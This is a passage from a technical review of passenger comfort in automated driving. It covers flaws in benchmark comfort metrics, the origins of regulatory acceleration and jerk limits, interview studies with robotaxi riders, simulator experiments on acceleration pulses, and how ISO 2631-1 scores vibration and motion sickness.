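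The theory of omitted attributes predicts this pattern, but not every study found it. *GWMDriveVLA* found no clear change on a harder set of scenes. *When the Score Becomes the Target* found a gain of 1.9 points under the second version's score, but it doesn't report extended comfort, which may explain the disagreement. It also found that NoRD, another planner trained on the first score, improved in lane keeping and history comfort. NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve on everything at once.

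### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA, scores comfort by applying nuPlan's limits to each second of a drive. *Comfortably Stuck* found that this score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight planners. The two planners with the highest comfort scores, UniAD and VAD, were stationary for nearly half the time and had the two lowest driving scores.

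Programming errors caused part of the problem. The code assumed ten measurements per second when CARLA recorded twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk, and it compared degrees with limits set in radians, which inflated yaw readings about 57 times. Moving cars therefore almost always failed the comfort check. Even with the code fixed, every second a car spent parked still counted as comfortable. *Comfortably Stuck* proposes scoring each hundredth of the route instead, which cuts the score's correlation with stationary time to 0.06.

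*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves Bench2Drive's comfort score out of its main comparisons for the same reason, even though its planners ranked second and fourth on that score. It adds that the comfort limits came from ordinary driving, whereas Bench2Drive is full of emergencies that often call for hard braking or swerving.

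With the corrected score, faster planners tended to be less comfortable, but *Comfortably Stuck* found no sign that, at the same speed, better driving meant a rougher ride. CaRL, the only one of the eight planners trained by reinforcement learning, was the most comfortable for its speed even though its reward had no comfort term. This is only one planner, and its comfort was measured against nuPlan's limits, not rated by passengers, but it shows that leaving out a comfort term doesn't always produce an uncomfortable ride. Something else in the reward or the training may discourage harsh motion.

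Waymo's 2025 dataset for end-to-end driving, in which one network goes from camera images to a trajectory, uses human ratings instead of fixed limits to score planners. People rated candidate trajectories from 0 to 10, and a planner's score depends on how closely its trajectory matches the rated ones. The raters could judge whether braking looked necessary, but they worked from recordings and could not feel it.

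### Where the limits came from

ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, limits average braking to 3.5 m/s² above 72 km/h and allows harder braking at low speed. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, limits the sideways acceleration and jerk that a lane-keeping system may cause. Neither cites passenger tests for its figures. *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (2024) uses the same sideways acceleration and jerk values as Regulation No. 79 for its reference limits.

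| Source | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Origin of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan; NAVSIM history comfort | 2.40 speeding up, 4.05 braking, 4.89 sideways | 4.13 longitudinal, 8.37 total | Recorded human driving |
| NAVSIM extended comfort | 0.7 between successive plans | 0.5 between successive plans | An earlier planner, Hydra-MDP++; no data given |
| ISO 15622, above 72 km/h | 2.0 speeding up, 3.5 braking | 2.5 when braking begins | No passenger tests cited |
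| UN Regulation No. 79, passenger cars | 3 sideways | 5 sideways | No passenger tests cited |

Other projects reuse NAVSIM's limits. The documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, repeats both sets in *EPDMS Metrics*, and *CodeWAM* (2026) uses the extended-comfort limits to score a new planner.

nuPlan's documentation says its developers set the limits "empirically" by examining the trajectories of expert drivers. That is a real empirical basis, but for a different question. It tells engineers how harshly people drive, not how much harshness passengers like, and most respondents to Ittner's questionnaire said they had felt uncomfortable in the front passenger seat.

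*Shift & Drift* (2026) shows what follows from defining comfort this way. Its test scenes come from dense European streets full of pedestrians. Its developers checked the recorded human drivers against nuPlan's limits, concluded that the limits would penalise reasonable driving, and raised the longitudinal jerk limit from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³. The higher limit makes sense if the aim is to detect abnormal driving, but being driven in Europe does not make passengers less sensitive to jerk.

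*Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), a driving-simulator study, cites earlier work that put the limit of comfortable longitudinal jerk at 1 m/s³ and of acceptable jerk at 2 m/s³. nuPlan's limit is about four times the comfort limit. Laboratory tests would be needed to show how well either number predicts discomfort.

*Comfort by Construction* (2026) bases the limits of its "normal" profile on evidence from seated occupants and those of its "aggressive" profile on the extremes of human driving. The planner can choose only actions within the selected profile's limits, so comfort is a hard constraint.

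### Objectives that nobody outside can read

All of this evidence comes from research papers and public benchmarks. Companies mostly keep their own cars' objectives private. Waymo's posts, for instance, give no comfort weights. An audit of published formulas therefore can't establish what robotaxi objectives leave out.

Companies may also have better comfort data than they publish. Motional, the robotaxi company behind nuPlan, says that trained staff log uncomfortable moments on a tablet during test rides, and that it is using biometric measurements to locate the bumps and jolts that bother people. It is also looking for a driving style that suits most riders, since one passenger's comfortable ride may feel too aggressive to another. nuPlan's pass/fail check includes none of this information.

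## What riders say they want: interviews, workshops and surveys

Published objectives contain only what engineers thought to include. Rating scales have the same limitation, because passengers can score only the items on the form. An open question such as "how was your ride?" lets passengers raise something nobody listed. But according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten US adults have never ridden in one, so a survey of the general public mostly collects guesses.

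### Rides with a hidden driver

Researchers can get around this with a Wizard-of-Oz ride, in which a human drives while passengers experience the ride as automated. The name comes from *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard is a man working machinery behind a curtain.

Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, describe a simulated automated ride in Delft, the Netherlands. They fitted an electric Nissan van with wooden shields that hid the driver and blocked the side windows. Passengers sat in the back and watched the road on three screens showing live video from cameras on the van. An announcement told them when the autopilot came on. The researchers introduced the driver as a safety driver who would handle emergencies, and explained the deception only after the interview.

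This method puts passengers among real cyclists and traffic lights without relying on an experimental planner, but they end up judging a person's driving. The four Delft drivers had instructions to brake gently, avoid abrupt manoeuvres and keep large distances from other road users. Passengers who praised the van for anticipating pedestrians were praising a human driver's skill. Deng and He (2026) object in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* that such rides can't faithfully reproduce how robotaxis drive. The Delft study is therefore better evidence of what passengers notice than of how they would react to a planner's driving.

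### What older passengers noticed in Delft

The 27 passengers were between 61 and 88 years old, and 25 had higher education. Each took a ride of about 20 minutes on a 7 km loop through city streets, countryside and a stretch of motorway. A half-hour interview with 12 main questions followed. Peng and colleagues sorted the answers into nine themes and 32 sub-themes.

All 27 riders talked about driving style, but the researchers had asked them to watch for it. Sixteen mentioned the distance to other road users, ten mentioned speed, and ten mentioned acceleration or braking. Riders liked early braking, gradual lane changes and slow turns, and several complained that the van slowed too late for speed bumps.

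Other needs had little or nothing to do with motion:

- Fourteen wanted to understand the vehicle's decisions. Some didn't see why it had overtaken a truck, for example.
- Eight wanted some control or influence, such as an override button in case the vehicle missed an object or came under cyber-attack.
- Five wanted information about what the vehicle was doing, including its current speed. People feel changes in speed much better than they feel a constant speed.
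- Ten discussed the safety driver. One woman said she would not have felt relaxed without him.
- Six mentioned the heat or the lack of fresh air. The rides took place in summer and the van had no air conditioning.

Some of these complaints are about the experiment more than automated cars. Twenty people mentioned the screens, which made some of them dizzy, and several wished for windows.

The counts are also a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone discussed reading, working or resting in a future automated car, but one of the 12 questions asked about that. The 26 people who talked about the vehicle's capabilities are more telling, because no question asked about these directly. They wondered whether it could detect speed bumps or cope with the bicycles in the city centre. When it reacted late to a traffic light, it seemed to some like a distracted driver. Knox and colleagues described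 much the same worry in passengers whose driver brakes late.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a great deal of personalisation might be unnecessary, since participants were willing to adapt to a style unlike their own. Twenty minutes with drivers who had been told to drive gently is weak evidence for that conclusion. Four of the participants also asked for choices, and one wanted to tell the car to take its time and "cut the corners calmly".

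### What experts mean by comfort

The Delft questions came from an earlier model of comfort, which Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*. They developed it in a two-hour online workshop in July 2021 with nine experts from universities and industry. The experts wrote notes on what makes a taxi, bus or train ride comfortable or uncomfortable, then discussed what changes when the vehicle drives itself. The organisers sorted the notes into seven categories of comfort and ten of discomfort. Good communication, a design that meets expectations and distrust of AI appeared only in the notes on automated vehicles.

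The resulting model has two layers:

- **Physical comfort** depends on the forces on the head and body, vibration, noise, temperature and the seat.
- **Psychological comfort** depends on trust, perceived safety, privacy, how natural the driving feels, awareness of the surroundings, being able to do other things, and whether the ride meets expectations.

Driving style, the road and the traffic affect both layers, and each layer affects the other. Hard braking, for instance, is physically unpleasant and also stops people from reading. One expert gave a purely psychological example, the embarrassment of sitting in an automated car stuck behind an obstacle while human drivers go around it.

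The workshop did not produce a single definition of comfort. Peng's (2024) doctoral thesis, which includes the workshop, defines it as "a state involving subjective feelings of ease and pleasantness", a definition the Delft researchers quote. Peng adds that eliminating discomfort is not enough, and that comfort changes with expectations, communication and traffic. After the interviews, Peng and colleagues shortened the definition to the absence of negative states and the presence of ease.

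This matters for objectives because their comfort terms are nearly always penalties. The best possible score is zero, which means that the car has avoided the kinds of discomfort the formula measures. By either definition, that doesn't make the passenger comfortable. Nine Delft passengers also described comfort and discomfort together, such as jolts from speed bumps on a trip they still called comfortable overall.

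The model has had little testing. All nine experts are among the paper's authors, and the model's arrows between factors come from earlier literature and the experts' judgement. The Delft interviews supported many of its factors, but the interview questions were based on the model, and such questions tend to produce answers that fit. The interviews also identified a factor the model had left out, the vehicle's perceived capabilities, and that finding is therefore more convincing than the support for factors already in the model.

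### Why a single rating can mislead

In doctoral research at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Makris studied comfort inside the car, beginning with posture and seat-belt fit and widening the scope over four studies. The research combined questionnaires, interviews and video of passengers on the road with written comments from a broader survey.

Makris concludes that ride comfort has physical, psychological and functional dimensions. Functional comfort means being able to do things during the ride. It is central because passengers use activities to regulate their physical and psychological comfort. For example, someone who feels uneasy in heavy traffic might look at a phone to avoid watching the traffic.

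Passengers also keep reassessing their comfort, and their assessment can change with what they are doing and paying attention to. The same passenger might therefore give different scores ten minutes apart even if the driving hasn't changed. An engineer who had only the scores could easily attribute the difference to the planner. Makris used the interviews and written comments to interpret the questionnaires and video. Only one of the four studies used a car with an automated driving function, so most of this evidence comes from passengers of human drivers.

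In an earlier study, *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold had 55 people ride a shuttle at a test site, facing forwards or backwards, at up to 8 or 16 km/h. Speed and seat direction significantly affected trust but not comfort, though the two ratings were strongly correlated. Paddeu and colleagues interpret trust as an important predictor of comfort. This is plausible, but correlated ratings can't establish which influences the other.

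### Complaints from people who use robotaxis

In late 2025, Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, all aged 19 to 29, whose experience ranged from a single ride to more than 100. Sixteen had used Apollo Go, Baidu's service. The researchers also took 22 rides themselves and kept diaries.

A common complaint was that the cars were too cautious. One passenger thought this also made the ride uncomfortable, because other drivers cut in front of the rule-abiding car and it had to brake hard. If that is right, a heavier penalty on braking would not solve the problem by itself, and the planner would also need to predict how other drivers respond to its caution. But this passenger had taken only one ride, at least five months before the interview, and may have misremembered how often the car braked or misunderstood why.

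Some support comes from the 2023 U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study by the market-research company J.D. Power, in which people who thought robotaxis drove worse than humans mentioned abrupt and unnecessary stopping. However, the 408 respondents included people who had only seen a robotaxi and so could not have felt the braking. The 2024 edition covered five set categories, one of which combined comfort with convenience, so that category's score doesn't measure comfort separately.

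Not everyone in China disliked the caution. One woman found slow driving reassuring after rides with human drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights. Another passenger, who expected a robotaxi to be well behaved, was shocked when one cut in. Giving travel time enough weight to suit an impatient passenger would probably upset these two.

Slowness can also be frightening. One of the researchers panicked during a ride when the car began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher wanted to get out but couldn't find an emergency button, and eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen. A remote operator then stopped the car. A formula based on acceleration and jerk would probably have rated that part of the trip as very comfortable.

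Many of the other complaints lay outside the planner's control. Some users had to walk ten or twenty minutes to a fixed pick-up point. One got out beside 200 metres of guardrail and had to walk along the road with cars passing close by. Users also wanted the car to explain sudden stops. One said the car sometimes commented on the traffic, but always with the same sentence.

### Which wishes fit into an objective

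| What people asked for | Who raised it | Can a planner's objective express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth driving | Delft passengers, experts, robotaxi users | Yes, through acceleration and jerk |
| Larger gaps to others | Delft passengers | Yes, through a cost for closeness beyond what safety requires |
| Less hesitation | Robotaxi users, one expert | Yes, through travel time, though this competes with larger gaps |
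| Early reactions | Delft passengers | Partly; a cost on late braking helps only if the car detects the hazard in time |
| Predictability | Delft passengers, robotaxi users | Partly; the formula can penalise changes of plan, but it doesn't know what the passenger expected |
| Being told what the car will do, and why | Delft passengers, experts, robotaxi users | No; the planner can supply its intended path, but a screen or voice must convey it |
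| Convenient pick-up and drop-off | Robotaxi users | Mostly no; the service chooses the place, and the planner can adjust only the last few metres |
| Control over driving style | Delft passengers, experts, robotaxi users | Only through adjustable weights, which need information from the passenger |
| An override or emergency button | Delft passengers, robotaxi users | No; this is a separate control that interrupts the planner |
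| Fresh air and a comfortable temperature | Delft passengers | No |

Passengers may not use the control over driving style that they ask for, though such control looks like the easiest way to deal with disagreement between them. One robotaxi user wanted to tell the car to hurry and not to worry about comfort. Another feared that anyone who raised the speed would be to blame for a crash, and thought it might be safer to leave the setting alone. None of these studies offered passengers a real choice between a faster ride and a smoother one.

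Riders' behavior can be as hard to interpret as what they say. Knox and colleagues suggested judging passenger experience by whether people use a service again. But low fares were a major reason for trying robotaxis in China, where one passenger paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that might have cost 30 by taxi. Riders may therefore come back for the price even if they dislike how the car brakes.

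A passenger who wanted separate modes for urgent and relaxed trips also said that booking a ride shouldn't be like filling out a questionnaire. If most people feel that way, the car will usually drive with its default weights. Interviews can help engineers decide which attributes need a weight, but not how large each weight should be. Peng and colleagues left it to quantitative studies to establish how large a gap is sufficient and how late a reaction is too late.

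## Laboratory tests of vibration, acceleration and jerk

In a laboratory, researchers can control the motion exactly and ask people how uncomfortable it was. ISO 2631-1, the standard method for judging vibration, is based on such experiments, many from the 1970s. A more recent experiment used short pushes like those of everyday driving, and its results support penalizing acceleration much more clearly than penalizing jerk.

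### How ISO 2631-1 scores a ride

ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997) covers vibration that reaches the whole body through a supporting surface, such as a seat or a floor. It applies to vehicles, buildings and places near working machinery. For comfort it considers frequencies from 0.5 to 80 Hz, and it treats the slower motions that cause sickness separately. The basic calculation has five steps:

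1. Place a sensor between the passenger and the seat, and record the longitudinal, lateral and vertical acceleration.
2. Apply a frequency weighting, a filter that counts vibration more at the frequencies to which people are most sensitive.
3. Take the root mean square (r.m.s.) of each weighted signal, by squaring it, averaging it over the ride and taking the square root.
4. Combine the three directions by squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root again.
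5. Look up the total in a list of verbal bands.

The effect of vibration on people depends on its frequency. Griffin, a specialist in human vibration, gives the example of an r.m.s. acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which makes people sick at 0.25 Hz but not at 4 Hz, though vertical motion at 4 Hz can make them spill their drinks. The standard's comfort weighting for horizontal motion leaves vibration at 1 Hz almost unchanged and cuts vibration at 6.3 Hz to about a third. Its weighting for vertical motion halves vibration at 1 Hz and leaves it almost unchanged at 5 Hz.

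Suppose a car on a rough street shakes its passenger at a single frequency in each direction:

| Direction | r.m.s. acceleration (m/s²) | Frequency (Hz) | Weighting | Weighted value (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | 0.30 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| Lateral | 0.40 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Vertical | 0.50 | 5 | 1.04 | 0.52 |

The total is

$$a_v = \sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.36^2 + 0.52^2} \approx 0.70 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

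The standard's bands are "not uncomfortable" below 0.315 m/s², "a little uncomfortable" from 0.315 to 0.63, "fairly uncomfortable" from 0.5 to 1, "uncomfortable" from 0.8 to 1.6, "very uncomfortable" from 1.25 to 2.5 and "extremely uncomfortable" above 2. This ride is therefore fairly uncomfortable. The bands overlap because people's reactions overlap. *Development of a GIS-Based Methodology for the Management of Stone Pavements* notes that the bands are guidance for public transport. The standard sets no comfort limit.

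### Where the standard fits driving badly

ISO 2631-1 can give different results for the same ride because a note in the standard allows engineers without a backrest sensor to multiply the horizontal values by 1.4 to compensate. In the example, this raises the total from 0.70 to 0.84 m/s², which falls in both the "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable" ranges.

The frequency range is a bigger problem for planners. The five-second lane change described earlier has a frequency of 0.2 Hz, well below the standard's range for comfort. Its r.m.s. acceleration is 0.64 m/s², but the weighting filter reduces this to about a quarter, or 0.16 m/s². The filter removes constant acceleration altogether, so it passes even less of steady braking, little more than the start and end of the stop.

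Averaging can also hide a single jolt. A one-second jolt that pushes the passenger one way and then the other, peaking at 2 m/s², would have an r.m.s. value of 1.4 m/s². Averaged over a minute of otherwise perfectly smooth driving, the value would be 0.18 m/s², which counts as "not uncomfortable". The standard has supplementary methods that give occasional shocks more influence. Engineers can also average over shorter periods. The stone-pavement project, for example, calculates a new value every second from two seconds of data.

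ISO 2631-1 also warns that the same vibration may be unacceptable in one situation and "pleasant or exhilarating" in another.

The method suits road roughness best. Several studies cited in *Road Recognition Based on Vehicle Vibration Signal and Comfortable Speed Strategy Formulation* found that vibration increases with speed, so a planner could use the ISO score to decide how much to slow down on cobbles. *Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives* uses the score to compare planners, but calculates it from acceleration at the car's centre of gravity, which leaves out how the seat changes the vibration before it reaches the passenger.

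### Short pushes in a moving simulator

To get figures for ordinary driving, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, tested 23 staff and students (average age 29) at Delft University of Technology. Each person sat in the driver's seat of half a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform, wearing a seat belt and a neck collar. They kept their eyes closed and their hands in their laps while the platform made 136 movements in random order.

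Each movement was a single pulse of acceleration, first one way and then the other. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. Some pulses followed a sine wave and others a triangular wave, in which acceleration rises and falls at a constant rate. The platform could produce 34 combinations of shape, acceleration and jerk, and each participant felt every combination forwards, backwards, to the left and to the right.

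Participants first felt an average pulse and were told to count its discomfort as 100. They then rated every pulse relative to it, so one that felt twice as uncomfortable scored 200. Afterwards they wrote down the number they would give to each of seven labels, from "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers used each participant's numbers for the labels to convert everyone's ratings to one seven-step scale.

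Acceleration mattered most. Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 people, and de Winkel and colleagues estimated where each label ended. The figures below are for sine pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³:

| Rating | Peak acceleration, forward (m/s²) | Peak acceleration, sideways (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 | up to 0.03 |
| Very good | up to 0.56 | up to 0.31 |
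| Good | up to 0.89 | up to 0.64 |
| So-so | up to 1.23 | up to 0.98 |
| Bad | up to 1.89 | up to 1.64 |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 | up to 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 1.87 |

People tolerated less sideways acceleration, probably because a car seat supports the back better than the sides. The limits were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pulses than for forward ones, though 12 people found backward motion worse and six found it better. Every pulse pushed people in both directions, so this comparison may understate the difference between speeding up and braking.

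The figure for "terrible" forward motion is an extrapolation, since no pulse exceeded 2 m/s². The labels may also be relative, because after an hour of nothing but pushes a person may call the strongest ones terrible simply because they were the strongest. Drivers often brake at levels labelled "bad" in this table. Hoberock (1976), in *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles*, describes an experiment in which Mortimer and colleagues put a recording accelerometer in a University of Michigan pool car. Of 8,934 brake applications, 35% exceeded 0.15 g (1.47 m/s²), though only 2.5% exceeded 0.3 g.

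Even allowing generously for this, nuPlan's sideways acceleration limit of 4.89 m/s² looks lax, since the Delft ratings reached "terrible" at well under half that value.

### Which formula predicted the ratings

De Winkel's team also tested how well existing models predicted each person's ratings. They measured this with adjusted R², the share of variation in the ratings that a model accounts for, corrected for the number of variables it uses.

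| Model | What it calculates | Median adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| ISO vibration model | r.m.s. of the weighted acceleration | 0.24 |
| ISO shock model | Peaks in the predicted response of the spine | 0.61 |
| Perceived-intensity model | Peak motion as sensed by the inner ear | 0.64 |
| The team's own regression | Peak acceleration, peak jerk, direction and shape | 0.75 |

The shock model comes from a different part of ISO 2631 and predicts health effects. It raises each peak to the sixth power before adding them, so the largest peak dominates the result. The outputs of the shock and perceived-intensity models correlated with peak acceleration at above 0.9, compared with 0.49 for the vibration model. This difference probably explains most of the gap. The regression had an advantage over all three models because it also included direction.

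De Winkel and colleagues conclude that the vibration model is unsuitable for the pulses typical of car travel. They say it predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies, whereas participants reported less. This is puzzling because the standard's horizontal weighting falls steeply above 2 Hz, and the very low score may partly reflect how the team applied the filter. But the broader conclusion doesn't depend on the filter. When the team replaced peak acceleration with unweighted r.m.s. acceleration in their regression, the median fit fell from 0.75 to 0.57.

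For a given acceleration, participants rated the slowest pulses, those below about 0.7 Hz, as the most uncomfortable. Most braking and steering falls in this range, where the standard's comfort method provides the least guidance.

### Why higher jerk went with less discomfort

On average, discomfort fell slightly as jerk increased, although the team had expected it to rise. In the regression for the whole group, each extra 1 m/s³ of peak jerk lowered the discomfort rating by 0.052 steps, or about a third of a step between 8 and 15 m/s³. An extra 1 m/s² of forward acceleration raised the rating by 2.3 steps.

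This does not show that people like jerk. For a sine pulse with peak acceleration $A$ and duration $T$, peak jerk is

$$J = \frac{2\pi A}{T}.$$

At a fixed acceleration, an experimenter can raise the jerk only by shortening the pulse. At 1.7 m/s², a pulse with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³ lasts 1.3 seconds and one with 15 m/s³ lasts 0.7 seconds. Participants may have disliked the extra jerk and still preferred the shorter pulse because it was over sooner.

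The results for triangular pulses fit this explanation. Twenty of the 23 participants found them more comfortable than sine pulses with the same peak acceleration $A$ and peak jerk $J$. A triangular pulse lasts $4A/J$ seconds, 36% less than the matching sine pulse. The triangular shape may also have helped, but the experiment can't separate the effects of shape and duration.

Participants also differed in how they responded to jerk. The regressions found an effect in 18 people, of whom 12 were less uncomfortable when jerk was higher and six were more uncomfortable. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the split. Afterwards, some participants said that the briefest pulses were too short to bother them, while others said that a stronger kick felt worse. If both reactions are real, they would partly cancel out and leave a group average close to zero.

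De Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that higher jerk makes discomfort worse, and they suggest that both jerk and duration may matter. They did not test accelerations that switch on or off almost instantly, as when a car brakes abruptly. The neck collar may also have affected the results, because jerk is most obvious when it rocks the head and a collar limits that movement.

### Older evidence from trains

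Rail engineers were concerned with jerk long before cars were automated. Hoberock surveyed eleven studies of longitudinal motion, most of which rated steady accelerations of 0.11 to 0.15 g (1.08 to 1.47 m/s²) as acceptable on public transport. He thought passengers were unlikely to accept jerk above 0.30 g per second (2.94 m/s³), but the studies' methods differed too much for him to draw a firm conclusion about any particular combination of acceleration and jerk. His acceleration range agrees well with the upper end of "so-so" in the Delft tests, but jerk in those tests reached five times his limit without increasing average discomfort.

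Much of the difference may be because some passengers stand. Powell and Palacín (2015), in *Passenger Stability Within Moving Railway Vehicles*, explain how a standing passenger stays upright when a train brakes. Leg muscles need about 0.12 seconds to react, and a larger movement that bends the hips takes about a second. Passengers therefore have time to lean against a deceleration that builds up slowly, but topple much as a rigid block would if it arrives at once. In one experiment they review, unsupported passengers facing forwards lost their balance at an average of 0.13 g, compared with 0.27 g for those holding a vertical rail. A seated, belted passenger needs only to steady the head and upper body, so a jerk limit meant to keep people on their feet may be stricter than a car requires.

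A British Railways study of trains on curves found that seated passengers tolerated somewhat more sideways acceleration than standing ones, and that the limits rose when the jerk was lower. The sideways force on a curve lasts many seconds, whereas the Delft pulses were very brief. Jerk may matter more at the start of a sustained force than in a very short one.

Swedish rail research produced the lowest figures. According to de Winkel and colleagues, 20% of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³, and half did at 1.18 m/s² and 0.6 m/s³. These values depend heavily on how the researchers smoothed the measurements. A different pair of filters gave thresholds of 0.52 m/s² for acceleration and 1.18 m/s³ for jerk, and that jerk threshold is nearly three times the earlier 0.42 m/s³.

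Smoothing affects jerk so much because jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, and calculating it amplifies small, rapid fluctuations in the acceleration signal. Researchers therefore filter the signal first, but the filter can remove real jolts along with the noise. Averaging over one second, for example, erases a steady 2 Hz vibration. A jerk limit therefore means almost nothing unless the filter is also specified. A study of everyday driving that averaged over one second put the 99th percentile of jerk at 2.6 m/s³. De Winkel's team suspected that such filtering had hidden uncomfortable jerks, so they tested values up to 15 m/s³.

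The Swedish numbers nevertheless appear in the literature on self-driving cars. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort*, give 0.84 m/s² and 0.42 m/s³ as the thresholds at which discomfort begins in automated vehicles. They attribute the figures to recent work, but both are identical to the rail values. A planner that kept jerk to 0.42 m/s³ would need almost five seconds to reach a deceleration of 2 m/s².

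### Drivers who preferred more jerk

Kim and Yang (2024), in *Toward better drivability*, asked whether people always want acceleration to build up gently. Fifteen expert drivers, all male Hyundai employees, drove a hybrid car in electric mode on the company's test track. When they pressed the accelerator while cruising, the car reached the same target acceleration in one of five ways. Acceleration rose almost immediately in some profiles, at a steady rate in others, and slowly at first in the rest. The drivers chose the better profile from each pair they compared.

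With a light press at 30 km/h, the straight-line profile won 39 of its 60 comparisons. The fastest-rising profile, with a peak jerk of about 14 m/s³, won only 21. With a firmer press at 60 km/h, the fastest-rising profile came first with 41 wins, even though its peak jerk of 10 m/s³ was the highest of the five. (The paper's ranking column puts a different profile first, but that column repeats the order from the previous experiment and contradicts the paper's own scores.)

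The correlation between peak jerk and preference was −0.64 in the light-press test and about +0.63 at 60 km/h. With only five profiles, neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a correlation stronger than about 0.88 in either direction. Still, the preferred profile differed between the tests. A driver who presses the pedal at 60 km/h has asked for more speed, and a delay may feel like a fault in the car. The passengers of an automated car haven't pressed anything, so the same surge could surprise them. Kim and Yang tested only specialist drivers who are paid to notice jerk, so their results are a poor guide to what passengers want. The results do suggest that a single jerk penalty for every situation is too simple, even for these drivers.

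### What this means for a jerk penalty

The simple objective described earlier adds up squared acceleration and squared jerk. For one of the Delft sine pulses, the two terms are

$$\int a^2\,dt = \frac{\pi A^3}{J}, \qquad \int \dot a^2\,dt = \pi A J.$$

When peak jerk rises and peak acceleration stays the same, the acceleration term falls because the pulse is shorter, while the jerk term grows. At a peak acceleration of 1.7 m/s², raising peak jerk from 8 to 15 m/s³ cuts the acceleration term from 1.9 to 1.0 and raises the jerk term from 43 to 80. The average participant slightly preferred the pulse with higher jerk. The objective would score that pulse as better only if $w_J$ were less than about a fortieth of $w_A$.

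It would be a mistake to adopt that ratio as a design rule, or to drop the jerk term, because a car braking for a traffic light has to lose all of its speed however sharply the braking begins. A car that brakes from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 8.5 seconds to stop if the braking builds up and fades away at 2 m/s³, and 7.7 seconds if it does so at 10 m/s³. The passenger feels five times the jerk for a stop only 0.8 seconds shorter, so the advantage that brief pulses had in Delft almost disappears.

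To measure the effect of jerk properly, an experiment would have to keep the peak acceleration and the change of speed the same and vary only how abruptly the braking starts and ends. The Delft platform couldn't do this for realistic stops because it could move only about half a metre from its centre. Its longest pulse at 2 m/s² lasted one second.

Until someone runs that test on seated passengers, engineers have reason to keep a modest jerk penalty but little basis for choosing its size. They can be more confident about acceleration, for instance that sideways acceleration should be penalized more heavily than forward acceleration. If 0.98 m/s² sideways is as uncomfortable as 1.23 m/s² forward, the squared sideways term needs a weight about 1.6 times as large. The ratings also rose roughly in proportion to acceleration, so squaring it, though mathematically convenient, may exaggerate how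 much worse a hard push feels than a mild one.

### What simulator pulses leave out

Participants in Delft could not see where they were going, and some said that not knowing what would come next was uncomfortable in itself, so a view of the road might have improved their ratings. Being prepared can make a large difference to comfort. *Acceleration and Comfort in Public Ground Transportation*, a review of transit research, reports that a smooth jet take-off, at about 0.5 g, is not at all uncomfortable for someone who is seated and expecting it. That is more than twice the acceleration that would count as terrible by the Delft ratings.

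The pulses also came one at a time, with a rest between them, and there was no traffic. The tests therefore can't show how discomfort accumulates over half an hour, whether braking and turning together feel worse than either alone, or how a passenger judges a hard stop that avoids a cyclist.

In a study by Xu and colleagues, a trained driver took 60 people aged 21 to 28 around a test track for about half an hour each, performing 54 lane changes, turns, accelerations and stops. After each manoeuvre, the passengers pressed a button to report whether they had felt discomfort, while phones on their backs recorded how their bodies moved. Passengers in the same car often disagreed about the same manoeuvre, so the car's motion alone did not explain their discomfort. Among people of the same sex and similar susceptibility to motion sickness, those who reported discomfort had swayed faster.

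Swaying might cause discomfort, or people who are already tense might hold themselves differently. Either way, the car's acceleration and jerk were the same for both passengers, so an objective based only on those two quantities would have given them the same score.

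## Experiments on motion sickness

The pulses in the Delft comfort tests lasted a few seconds at most, too short to make anyone sick. Motion sickness builds up over minutes and depends on the frequency of the motion as well as its strength. Suppose one car sways its passengers from side to side once every five seconds (0.2 Hz) and another once a second (1 Hz), both with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s². Both stay well below the 2.2 m/s² cap in Mo's planner, and both add the same amount per minute to the squared-acceleration term. The squared-jerk term is 25 times larger for the faster sway. The simple objective therefore gives the slower sway a better score, even though the slower sway is the one that makes people sick.

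### A dose instead of a limit

Bos, Diels and Souman (2022), in *Beyond Seasickness*, explain how ISO 2631-1 scores sickness. A filter first picks out the slow motions, which the comfort weighting mostly removes. The formula then adds up what is left over the whole ride:

$$\text{MSDV} = \sqrt{\int_0^T a_w(t)^2\,dt}$$

MSDV stands for motion sickness dose value, $a_w$ is the filtered vertical acceleration and $T$ is the length of the ride in seconds. Dividing the dose by three gives the percentage of people in a mixed group of men and women who are expected to vomit. A filtered acceleration of 0.5 m/s² (root mean square) for 30 minutes gives a dose of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 1800} = 21.2$, so about 7% would vomit. After two hours the dose would be 42.4, and about 14% would vomit. Doubling the acceleration has the same effect on the dose as quadrupling the length of the ride.

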